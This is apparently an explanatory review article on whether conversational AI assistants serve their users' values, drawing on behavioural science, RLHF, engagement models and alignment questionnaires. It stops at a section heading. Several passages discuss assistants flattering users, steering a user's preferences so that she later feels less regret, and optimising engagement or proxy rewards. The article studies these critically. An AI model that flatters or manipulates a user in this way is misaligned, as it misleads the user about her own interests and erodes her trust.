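# Do conversational AI assistants serve their users' values? Evidence from behavioural science and human-computer interaction

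## What serving a user's values means

A conversational assistant is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that people use by talking or writing to it. People use it for work, and also for help with quarrels, relationships and decisions. Whether the assistant behaves in keeping with what its user considers important is one form of the problem that researchers call value alignment. Much research on that problem tests models on their own. Behavioural science, which examines how people judge and choose, and human-computer interaction (HCI), which examines how people use computer systems and how to design them, also study the people who use them. Both fields face the difficulty that "what the user wants" can mean several things, and an assistant that delivers one of them may fail on another.

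### One message, three answers

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with an old friend after cancelling a trip at two days' notice. She asks an assistant to write a message to patch things up, and says that honesty matters to her more than anything else. The assistant offers two drafts. In one, she admits that she cancelled because she got a better invitation. In the other, she says the cancellation was unavoidable and dwells on how patient she has been since. She sends the second, more flattering draft and feels good about it that evening, but a week later she wishes she had sent the honest one.

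Her instruction is a stated preference, what a person says she wants when asked. Her pick is a revealed preference, what a person's choices or ratings imply that she wants. Her regret suggests but does not establish a reflective value, one she still endorses after thinking it over with relevant information and experience. If the friend wrote back in anger, she might regret only that outcome, and the frank draft might have been received no better. Her regret is better evidence if she can say what was wrong with the message itself.

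The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives a longer list of six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel's case against relying on revealed preferences applies to the two drafts. Any behaviour fits many different aims, so the woman could have made her choice out of vanity, to avoid a scene, or because she liked the shorter text. People also choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, or give the future too little weight. And people with few opportunities learn to want less than they otherwise would.

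An informed preference, what a person would want if she were rational and had the facts, avoids some of these errors. It is the closest item on Gabriel's list to a reflective value, but a reflective value is something the person has actually come to endorse, while an informed preference belongs to an idealised version of her. Gabriel notes that informed preferences require a "corrective lens" over what people visibly choose. To use either standard, someone has to decide how long the person should reflect and what she should know.

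However, in the experiments of *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more accurately by making choices than by describing in writing what they wanted, and many did not recognise which method worked better for them. The reflective value may also not have existed beforehand. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older decision research to argue that people in unfamiliar situations rarely have ready-made preferences and instead form them through reflection. On that view, the week of second thoughts may have partly created the preference it seemed to reveal. Psychologists have several competing theories about why the three senses diverge.

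### Values, goals and preferences

The alignment literature often blurs these words. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from computer science and its neighbours, coding 85 of them in full, and found writers using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for the thing a system should align with. They propose to read the terms as three levels:

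- A value is general and abstract. People use it to form goals in particular situations and to evaluate the possibilities open to them.
- A goal is what a value turns into in a given context, and someone who inspects the goal cannot always tell which value produced it.
- A preference is a priority among particular options or outcomes, resting on the goals and values beneath it.

In the worked case, honesty is the value, repairing the friendship is the goal, and ranking one draft above the other is the preference. Much of the trouble arises at the level of the goal. An assistant that has correctly identified the goal still cannot tell whether the woman wants peace with her friend or wants her friend to know the truth, and the two call for different drafts. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an assistant misses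 the user's values in a similar way, but without any flattery. A lecturer has always refused thesis extensions for the sake of consistency. An assistant handling the lecturer's mail has all these precedents but not the values behind them, so it refuses a student with a family emergency, to whom the lecturer would have granted an extension.

McKinlay and colleagues offer the hierarchy as an interpretation of how the terms fit together, and only one person coded the data, so it is a sensible convention more than a finding. The confusion it addresses is real. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, which found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in place of values.

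*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) offers another definition, in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. This definition is practical because a researcher can ask a user to recall a choice she made by her values and then ask what she was attending to. McKinlay and colleagues report that people struggle to express values except through concrete examples.

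### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the papers in that review take their idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Earlier psychologists had listed values, but Schwartz proposed that they form a circle, each blending into the next like the colours on a colour wheel. A single action can usually serve neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, while values on opposite sides, such as excitement and security, usually conflict.

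Because the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it into as many values as they need. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19, which fall into four broader groups, with three of the 19 on the borders between groups.

| Higher-order group | Narrower values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring, dependability); universalism (concern, nature, tolerance) |
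| Conservation | Conformity (to rules, to other people's feelings); tradition; security (personal, societal) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power (over people, over resources) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (of thought, of action); stimulation |
| On a border | Humility, face, hedonism |

Values across these groups also differ in focus. Some have a personal focus, on outcomes for oneself, and others have a social focus, on outcomes for other people or institutions.

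Honesty is not one of the scheme's 19 values. In Schwartz's older survey, the item "honest" clustered with "helpful" and "forgiving" under benevolence, which means caring about people close to oneself. The flattering draft serves face, which Schwartz and colleagues define partly as "maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation". Face has a personal focus and lies roughly opposite benevolence on the circle of values. If the woman had chosen a soft draft to spare her friend's feelings, she would have been serving interpersonal conformity, the avoidance of upsetting others, which is much closer to benevolence. An observer would have seen her pass over the frank draft in either case.

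Researchers measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives a typical item: "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "values" never appears in the questionnaire, because people may never have put theirs into words. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. When the groups were pooled, the values fell around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts.

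That is a strong record for a psychological questionnaire, but it gives research on assistants little more than a baseline. The answers are self-reports, so they are closer to stated than to reflective values, and a high score for benevolence would not be enough to tell how the woman weighs frankness against her friend's feelings in this message. The theory also predates assistants. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) mapped the values studied in 411 papers onto Schwartz's scheme and had to add a fifth group, covering usability and human-likeness, for what people want from AI tools as such.

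### How assistants learn from people's choices

Developers turn a language model into an assistant in stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good answers, until it reliably replies to questions. Next they show people alternative answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a separate preference model (usually called a "reward model"), which gives any answer a numerical score. Last, the assistant generates many answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

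The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by one point should be chosen about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that this recovers only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions. A comparison can therefore show that the flattering draft beat the frank one, but not that both were poor.

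This recipe could miss a user's reflective values at every stage. The people who write the example answers do not know her. The people who compare answers do so on the spot, so the data cannot capture regret they feel a week later, and if the woman's own pick entered the training set, it would count as a vote for flattery. Raters also respond to things that nobody would list among their values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Features that the survey never asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. Those text measures are crude, however, and when the paper used other participants' impressions of each model instead,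 people's stated priorities did align with their ratings.

Fitting the preference model then combines many raters' choices into a single score. A rater who chose a draft for its honesty and one who chose it for its brevity affect that score in the same way. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that combining preferences this way can favour the majority of raters, and that raters' preferences may determine how a model treats people very different from them. The last stage, training the assistant on the score, amplifies any errors in it. Lambert calls the score "at best a proxy objective": if developers train too hard against it, the assistant's answers keep scoring higher after they have stopped improving. Developers therefore add constraints that keep the model close to where it started.

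Learning from comparisons is now only one part of an assistant's training. Developers also write principles or longer specifications for how the assistant should behave and use them to guide training, sometimes with another AI model judging the answers. A written principle can restore honesty where training on raters' votes had removed it. But developers choose the principles, and Gabriel and colleagues observe that they often do so through private decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. A principle may also define honesty differently from the user. In the influential "helpful, honest and harmless" framework, honesty means that the AI gives accurate information, including about itself. An assistant could meet that standard by telling the woman nothing false, and still draft a message that misleads her friend.

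### Alignment with whom, and in whose eyes

The friend also has a stake in the message. Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and they call an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. If the developer had tuned the assistant to flatter users so that they would come back, the developer would gain at the user's expense. If the woman had set out to deceive and the assistant had helped her, she would gain at someone else's expense. An assistant that refused to help with any private quarrel might restrict the user for the sake of some collective aim. The following sections review studies of alignment with the user and cover the other parties where their interests affect what the user gets.

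Even when only the user's values are considered, an assistant's actual alignment can differ from how aligned it seems. Hegemann and colleagues define perceived value alignment as how closely a person thinks a system's values, goals and preferences match their own, after interacting with it and observing what it does. They study perception because users cannot see a system's internal objectives and can judge only its behaviour. The woman would probably have rated the assistant highly on the evening she sent the message. A week later she would have rated it lower, although the assistant had not changed. Users can also underrate an assistant at first. One that urged her to send the frank draft might have seemed preachy that night but earned her reflective endorsement, meaning her approval on later consideration, by the weekend. Researchers cannot measure actual alignment directly, so they have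 to infer it from what users say, what they choose and what they think afterwards. The inference is weakest where the three disagree.

Behavioural science has methods for studying such disagreements. Researchers who study judgement have long estimated from people's repeated decisions how much weight each consideration carried, and compared the result with the weights those people report. Controlled experiments can separate an assistant's effect on users' views from what they would have thought anyway. HCI researchers study the exchange between user and assistant. How a system finds out what matters to someone, how it presents its reasons, and when it asks instead of acting all affect whether the user ends up with the message she would stand by, and a developer can redesign each of them. HCI researchers also consider how using a system changes people. Shen and colleagues found that alignment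 research had largely overlooked interaction and change over time, and they cite evidence that writing with an AI assistant altered how people wrote and how they saw their own writing.

Both fields began studying this problem only recently. McKinlay and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found no research explicitly aimed at improving how people express their values, goals or preferences to a machine. Most of the research relevant to the woman's message is more recent.

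## Theories of why words, choices and considered judgments differ

The woman who wanted to make up with her friend asked for an honest message, sent a flattering one and later regretted it. At least six theories from psychology and economics could explain this. According to some, she knew what she wanted and failed to act on it, while according to others she had no settled preference until the assistant showed her two drafts. Which explanation is right matters to a developer who wants to serve her, because it affects whether her words, her choice or her regret is the best evidence of her values. All six theories predate today's assistants, so applying them to chatbots is an extrapolation that needs testing.

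### Preferences constructed on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet gave a good chance of a modest prize, the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. People who were looking up a stored ranking would give the same answer both ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed instead that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this line of research that asking people for a preference already shapes it.

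A researcher could test whether people construct their preferences by asking half of a group of users to pick one of two message drafts and the other half to score each draft separately. If they do, the winning draft should sometimes change with the method. It should change more often for an awkward apology than for a meeting reminder, because people have written enough reminders to know what they like. A preference model trained on side-by-side comparisons would then partly reflect the format of the question.

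### Limits of introspection

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people often have no access to the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice with a plausible theory about why anyone would make it, much as an onlooker might.

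Critics have since pointed out that shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the last. Position would then have affected their choices only indirectly, so their failure to mention it is weaker evidence that they misunderstood their own reasons. The onlooker idea still provides a good test for chatbots. Researchers could randomise the order and length of two drafts, ask users to choose one and explain why, and ask other people to guess those reasons from the drafts alone. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, order and length should affect the choices, users should say they chose for honesty or tone, and the guesses should match the users' explanations about as well as if the guessers had made the choice themselves. If that happens, the woman may have sincerely asked for honesty, but her request may be a poor guide to what influences her choices.

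### The gap between intention and behaviour

The psychologist Paschal Sheeran puts more trust in what people say. His 2002 review pooled earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found that intentions explained 28% of the variation in behaviour. In the typical study that allowed the comparison, 47% of the people who intended to do something did not do it, while only 7% of those who had no such intention did it anyway. After forming an intention, a person still has to remember it, notice the right moment, get started and hold off competing aims. Across 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions, Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) found that a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

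If this is what happened to the woman, her stated preference was accurate and she needed help carrying it out. We would then expect many users who say they want an assistant to challenge them never to ask it to, or never to find the setting. A concrete plan should narrow this gap between intention and behaviour. To test this, researchers could have some users decide in advance to read the franker version first whenever they are about to send an apology. If those users send frank messages more often but rate honesty no higher than before, the intention-behaviour gap is a good explanation. If the plan changes nothing, something else is probably the cause.

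### Present bias

People also give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. The economist David Laibson's 1997 paper on "hyperbolic discounting" put this in a form that economists still use. In a simplified version, a person counts present effects in full and multiplies all later effects by a single weight. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 5 to a user now and costs her 7 next week, and that she weights delayed effects at 0.6. When the answer is on the screen, its value to her is

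5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8,

so she chooses it. If she decides a day ahead, the pleasure lies in the future too, and the value is

0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2,

so she rejects it. She learned nothing new in between. The only change is that the 5 moved from "later" to "now". With these payoffs, the reversal occurs for any weight below 5/7, or about 0.71. A person who discounted the future at a constant daily rate would not reverse, because looking at the same choice from a day earlier would shrink the gain and the cost by the same proportion.

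*AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy with roots in the British government, raises the concern, without presenting it as a finding, that chatbots may worsen present bias because they tend to give the response that earns the most positive feedback in the moment. Researchers could test this by letting users choose between frank and flattering feedback on a piece of writing, with some choosing a day early and others as the feedback arrives. If users are present-biased, more should choose frank feedback when deciding a day early, and some should want to lock in that choice. Only users who foresee their own lapses, whom economists call "sophisticated", have a reason to accept the lock. A user who declines it may be just as biased but "naive", the term for people who do not foresee their lapses.

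### Liking and wanting

In the explanations so far, users enjoy the flattering answers they choose. But Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who study the brain's reward systems, showed that an animal can pursue a reward without enjoying it more, and enjoy it without pursuing it. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions would not seek out food, but still made the facial movements that rats make when they taste something sweet. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, and that "liking" depends on other systems. In addiction, wanting can grow while liking stays the same or fades.

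That research is far removed from chatbots, and it doesn't show that a friendly reply acts on the brain like a drug. But the theory does predict that, over some weeks, users would open the app more often, or feel a stronger urge to, while rating each conversation as no more enjoyable. This pattern would help distinguish the theory from present bias, under which a regretted conversation can still be as enjoyable as the user expected. Researchers have since tested liking against wanting in a randomised trial.

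### Autonomy

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory concerns how a person comes to make a choice. It grew out of experiments such as one of Deci's from 1971, in which students paid to solve puzzles spent less free time on them once the payments stopped. Deci and Ryan hold that people need competence, close relationships and autonomy. By autonomy they mean acting willingly, which a person can do while relying on someone else. They place motives on a scale from outside pressure, through guilt, to goals a person has made her own. The woman might send the frank draft because the assistant shamed her into it, or because she could see why her friend deserved the truth. She would send the same message either way, but Deci and Ryan would expect only the willing choice to last.

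A study could give users the same advice in two tones, one that insists ("you must tell her") and one that offers a reason and an alternative. The theory predicts that similar numbers in each group might follow the advice that day, but that users who got a reason would be more likely to stand by the message later and to write frankly again without help. Researchers could not rely on asking users whether they felt free, because people rarely feel pressure from someone who agrees with them, and a flattering assistant might therefore score very highly on autonomy.

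### Why usage data can mislead a designer

Designers usually see only how long people stay and how often they return. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically modelled what goes wrong when a company infers users' wishes from such data. They assume the company only wants its users to be happy, so any harm in the model comes from the inference, not the pursuit of profit.

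The model describes a feed of posts or videos. Each user consists of an impulsive self ("system 1") and a forward-looking self ("system 2"). After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The average session then lasts

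1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its average net value to the forward-looking self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun, when she gets nothing and loses time. If the net value is negative, she stays away altogether.

We can treat messages to a chatbot as the items and use the illustrative values v = 2 and W = 1.

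| Design | q | p | Average messages per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A designer who looks at average session length would see the same improvement, from 5 messages to 8, whether the change had raised the user's net value to 8 or cut it to 2. If the designer kept making the chatbot harder to stop, average session length would peak at 10 messages, where the user's net value is 0. If it became any harder to stop, she would quit using it, and the designer would see a loyal user leave for no apparent reason. Studying how session lengths vary would not help either, because swapping the two probabilities in the harder-to-stop design, so that q is 0.75 and p is 0.8, leaves the distribution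 of session lengths unchanged but lowers the net value from 2 to 0.

In this model, more engagement can be good for users. If the content that is hardest to stop using is also more valuable, session length and net value rise together up to a point. Usage can be a misleading measure of value even when users have no impulsive self, because a product may take longer to deliver less. For example, an assistant that spreads a two-line answer over six turns would have longer sessions without being more useful.

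Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users to find out whether longer sessions go with more satisfaction. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the harder-to-stop design, users would say they had meant to stay for 5 messages but they actually stayed for 8, and the overrun of 3 implies a p of 0.75. The overrun is useful for diagnosis but would be a bad target, because it is also zero for people who never visit.

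The model does not fit assistants perfectly. A feed delivers the next item automatically, but a chatbot user has to type something, which gives her a moment to stop. The model also treats items as independent, whereas an assistant adapts to what the user has just written. More fundamentally, Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the forward-looking self's preferences are the user's actual ones. The model therefore cannot support the claim that considered wants should take priority, because it assumes that they should.

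### A formal condition for reflective endorsement

Kanwal and Tran also give authority to the later view, and they state it as a condition that an assistant has to meet. They write τ for a whole course of interaction: at each step, the state of the world, the user's preferences and beliefs, what the assistant did and how it presented it. The user's preferences at the end, at time T, are θ_T. A measure of dissatisfaction, D(τ; θ_T), is high if she would, judging by those final preferences, rather have had some readily available alternative. The assistant's way of behaving is acceptable only if

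D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where ε is the amount of regret that the designer is prepared to tolerate.

Because the condition covers the whole course of interaction, a blunt reply that stung at the time can still pass. But the result depends on when the interaction is assessed. The woman's flattering draft passes on the evening she sends it and fails a week later. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and which parts of the interaction count as open to revision.

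A more serious weakness of the condition is that the assistant may have helped to form the final preferences. Suppose the woman gives honesty a weight of h and comfort a weight of 1 − h. The frank draft scores 8 for honesty and 2 for comfort, and the flattering draft scores 3 and 7. Her dissatisfaction at having sent the flattering draft is the difference between the weighted totals, or 10h − 5. If h is 0.7, her dissatisfaction is 2, and with a tolerance of 1 the assistant fails. It could have passed by steering her to the frank draft, or by spending the week persuading her that tact matters more than candour. If that persuasion lowered h to 0.55, her dissatisfaction with the flattering draft would be only 0.5. Both behaviours meet the condition, so training on it alone would favour whichever was easier to learn.

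Kanwal and Tran anticipate this and add a limit on influence. They compare the user's expected preferences under the assistant with those under a reference policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap must stay below a cap at every step, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget. In the example, h has to fall below 0.6 for the flattering assistant to pass. If h would have stayed at 0.7 under the reference policy, a cap of 0.1 blocks the manipulation.

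This limit helps, but applying it requires knowing what the woman would have valued without the assistant. An experiment can estimate that for a group of users, and researchers have begun to test whether conversation shifts values at all, but no experiment can establish it for her alone. The limit also treats good and bad influence alike. The same drop to 0.55 would exceed it even if the assistant had truthfully shown her that her candour had hurt people. Kanwal and Tran's separate rule that the user's factual errors must not grow would rule out lies, but not a week of selective compliments. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it could also register no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to push her towards candour or tact.

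Designers could avoid relying on the user's final preferences by requiring the assistant's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the user might have. Kanwal and Tran discuss a proposal of this kind by Carroll and colleagues and conclude that the assistant would often do nothing. Using final preferences with a limit on influence looks like the better compromise. Most of the protection then comes from the limit, which is only as good as the reference policy, and designers have to choose that policy on ethical grounds.

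### The case for reflective values

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential reason for giving more weight to the later, considered view in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have desires, and they also have desires about which of these should move them. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One does not want the craving to move him, while the other does not care which of his desires does. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he has disowned. The woman may be in a similar position if she wants to be someone whom honesty moves but acted on a wish to look good.

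Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so one can ask whether the person wants to have it too. Frankfurt answered that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with a desire. This fairly describes how people stop asking, but it does not show that they were right to stop there.

Gabriel's case against revealed preferences rests on ordinary failings such as addiction and does not depend on a hierarchy of desires. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, meaning what a system morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. Under that standard, the interests of the woman's friend also carry some weight.

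Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that an assistant that has learned only how a user ranks options, and not her reasons, cannot extend the ranking to new situations in ways she would endorse. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as honesty and kindness, weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Her choice of a draft shows what she decided but very little about how she evaluated the options or weighed the concepts.

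Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general-purpose assistants follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than simply follow the user's informed preferences. Following those preferences is reasonable when they change because she has learned something. But if her values drift, or she deliberately takes up a new way of life, her later values are different but no better informed. She may also face options so unlike each other that she neither prefers one nor finds them equal. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user values, puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request, leaves hard choices to her, does not manipulate her, and respects other people. The proposal avoids having to find one correct ranking of the user's preferences, but society would have to agree on the details, which gives other people some say in how the assistant treats her.

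### Are "true" preferences a fiction?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is a correct ranking to find. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. They argue that these economists implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that no known psychology explains how such an agent would reason.

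Infante and colleagues' central example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imagined SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but logic alone does not determine how he should weigh one against the other. If reasoning leaves the matter open, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. Joe's choice is therefore not necessarily a distortion of a truer preference for fruit.

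Real experiments raise the same difficulty. In one that they cite, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. This apparently irrational difference does not show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low. Similarly, the present-bias calculation shows that the woman values the flattering answer at −1.2 the day before and 0.8 in the moment, but it takes a further argument to show that her earlier judgment is the clearer one. Appealing to a reflective "system 2" does not settle which valuation to trust. Infante and colleagues point out that slow, conscious thinking probably evolved to support the faster kind, so there is little reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

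The objection challenges a common justification for paternalism. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging", say that they want to make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues leave aside whether governments should be paternalistic. They observe that this aim makes intervention easier to accept, since the planner seems to correct a mistake instead of overruling a wish. But if Joe has no hidden preference for fruit, a planner who moves the fruit to the front is acting on the planner's own view of what is good for him. Likewise, a developer who limits an assistant's flattery because users "really" want candour may be imposing the developer's own preference.

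The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of those criticised by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, replied that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* recounts his example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each one. It seems safe to say that she would skip them if she were fully rational. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticised, but the example did not persuade them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes its own version of the approach, in which a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as few changes as possible. This version requires no inner agent, but it may not give a unique answer. The woman with two drafts could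 become consistent by giving up the flattering one or by admitting that honesty matters to her less than she said. The article therefore treats purified preferences as fallible evidence about a person's welfare.

A simpler reply is that a person has actually reached her reflective values, so a researcher can ask about them instead of reconstructing them. Infante and colleagues' objection is much stronger against a developer who infers what a user would think than against one who waits a week and asks her. But what a person concludes on reflection also depends on the circumstances. The same paper describes how the statistician Leonard Savage found that two of his own choices between gambles broke the rules of rational choice he had set out. He rephrased the problem, asked himself again what he preferred, and reversed one of the choices, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues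 see no reason to think that this train of thought led to the uniquely correct answer, and a different rephrasing might have led him to reverse the other choice.

Their argument does not support using revealed preferences to measure what people want, either. If the order of the drafts can sway the woman's choice, her click is no better a guide to her true wants than her regret is. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity. They do not object to a professional resolving a client's inconsistent answers to make a decision possible, provided that the professional does not present the result as what the client secretly wanted. A developer could likewise use a model of the user to make decisions without claiming that it shows what the user secretly wants.

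Sugden's alternative is to respect people's opportunities to choose without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. An assistant that did this would offer both drafts, explain how they differ, and let the user decide. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for hard choices, and it would have suited the woman better than a single flattering draft. The assistant would still not be neutral, because it has to show one of the drafts first.

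## Questionnaires for perceived value alignment

Theorists have not agreed on whether the woman's request, her choice or her regret best shows what she values. In the meantime, a researcher can compare two assistants by asking users how well each one fits their values. Their answers may instead reflect a related impression, such as how pleasant or competent the assistant seemed. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after.

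### Measuring values without defining them

To judge whether a measure captures values, we need to know what its makers mean by "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of the papers it reviewed left values undefined, and most used preferences instead. The review also found that 90% treated values as measurable and 91% did not say which group of people's values they meant.

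Some of these figures are less certain than they seem. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited at least one of four influential works on training models from human feedback, so their sample was likely to include many papers about preferences. The two people who coded each paper agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but their kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same answer, and a version that adjusts for this was 0.50. The exact figure of 79% is therefore doubtful, but the general pattern probably holds.

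Preference ratings are a poor substitute for asking about values if people prefer answers for other reasons. PRISM is a public dataset of conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers and explained their ratings. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify the explanations from conversations about values or controversial subjects, and found that only 11.4% explicitly mentioned a fit with the user's values. Values may have affected more of the ratings, since people are often unaware of what influenced them. Still, a researcher who treats every such rating as a judgment about values will mostly be measuring other things.

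User studies have asked about alignment more directly, but usually with questions written for the study at hand. For example, *Human Interactions, Values, and Experiences with Conversational AI*, a research agenda from Cambridge's HIVE CAI Research Lab, reports that users rated prototypes built with the lab's design toolkit as 60% better aligned with their own values than a control prototype. The agenda does not name the rating scale, and the percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. A rise from 2.5 to 4 on a scale numbered 1 to 5 is a 60% improvement. If the same answers are numbered 0 to 4, the rise is from 1.5 to 3, which is 100%.

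Even a validated questionnaire can define alignment in a way that few users would accept on reflection. According to Hegemann and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' scale for AI companions counts agreement with the user's opinions as one part of alignment. A sycophantic companion, which agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, would score well on that part.

### From 1,429 items to 13

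In October 2026 Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, a general questionnaire for any AI system whose behaviour a user can observe. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires on ten related subjects, such as teamwork, partnership and shared understanding. They reworded these to suit any system, largely with the help of a language model, and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, which left 274. Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or on scale development then rated how relevant each item was. The team kept the 106 items whose average rating was above the midpoint, a fairly lenient standard.

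About 600 people in the United States and Britain then rated the 106 items. Each of them watched or read one of six scenarios:

- a self-driving car
- a household robot
- a photo editor
- a chatbot that plans trips
- a care robot that enforces health goals against its user's will
- a chatbot that voices harmful ideas

The team used factor analysis to reduce the 106 items to a usable number. This method finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. For example, people who agree that a system "can put itself in my shoes" might also tend to agree that it knows why they prefer something, whatever they think of the result. A single underlying judgement might then explain both answers. Statisticians call this presumed judgement a factor, and an item's "loading" shows how closely its answers follow that factor.

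The team settled on two factors. They kept items that loaded strongly on one and hardly at all on the other, which left 15. They then tested this structure on 259 new people, a step called confirmatory factor analysis, and dropped two more items, one because it was redundant and one because it fitted badly. The remaining 13 items matched the two-factor pattern well. (The paper's head counts do not quite add up. It gives both 601 and 607 people for the larger study, and its stated exclusions would leave 255 people in the smaller one, not 259. These differences are too small to matter.)

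Eight of the 13 items form the value understanding subscale, which covers whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. The other five form the value manifestation subscale, which covers whether the system's actions and results reflect that. A typical manifestation item is "led me away from what I wanted".

### Scoring one respondent

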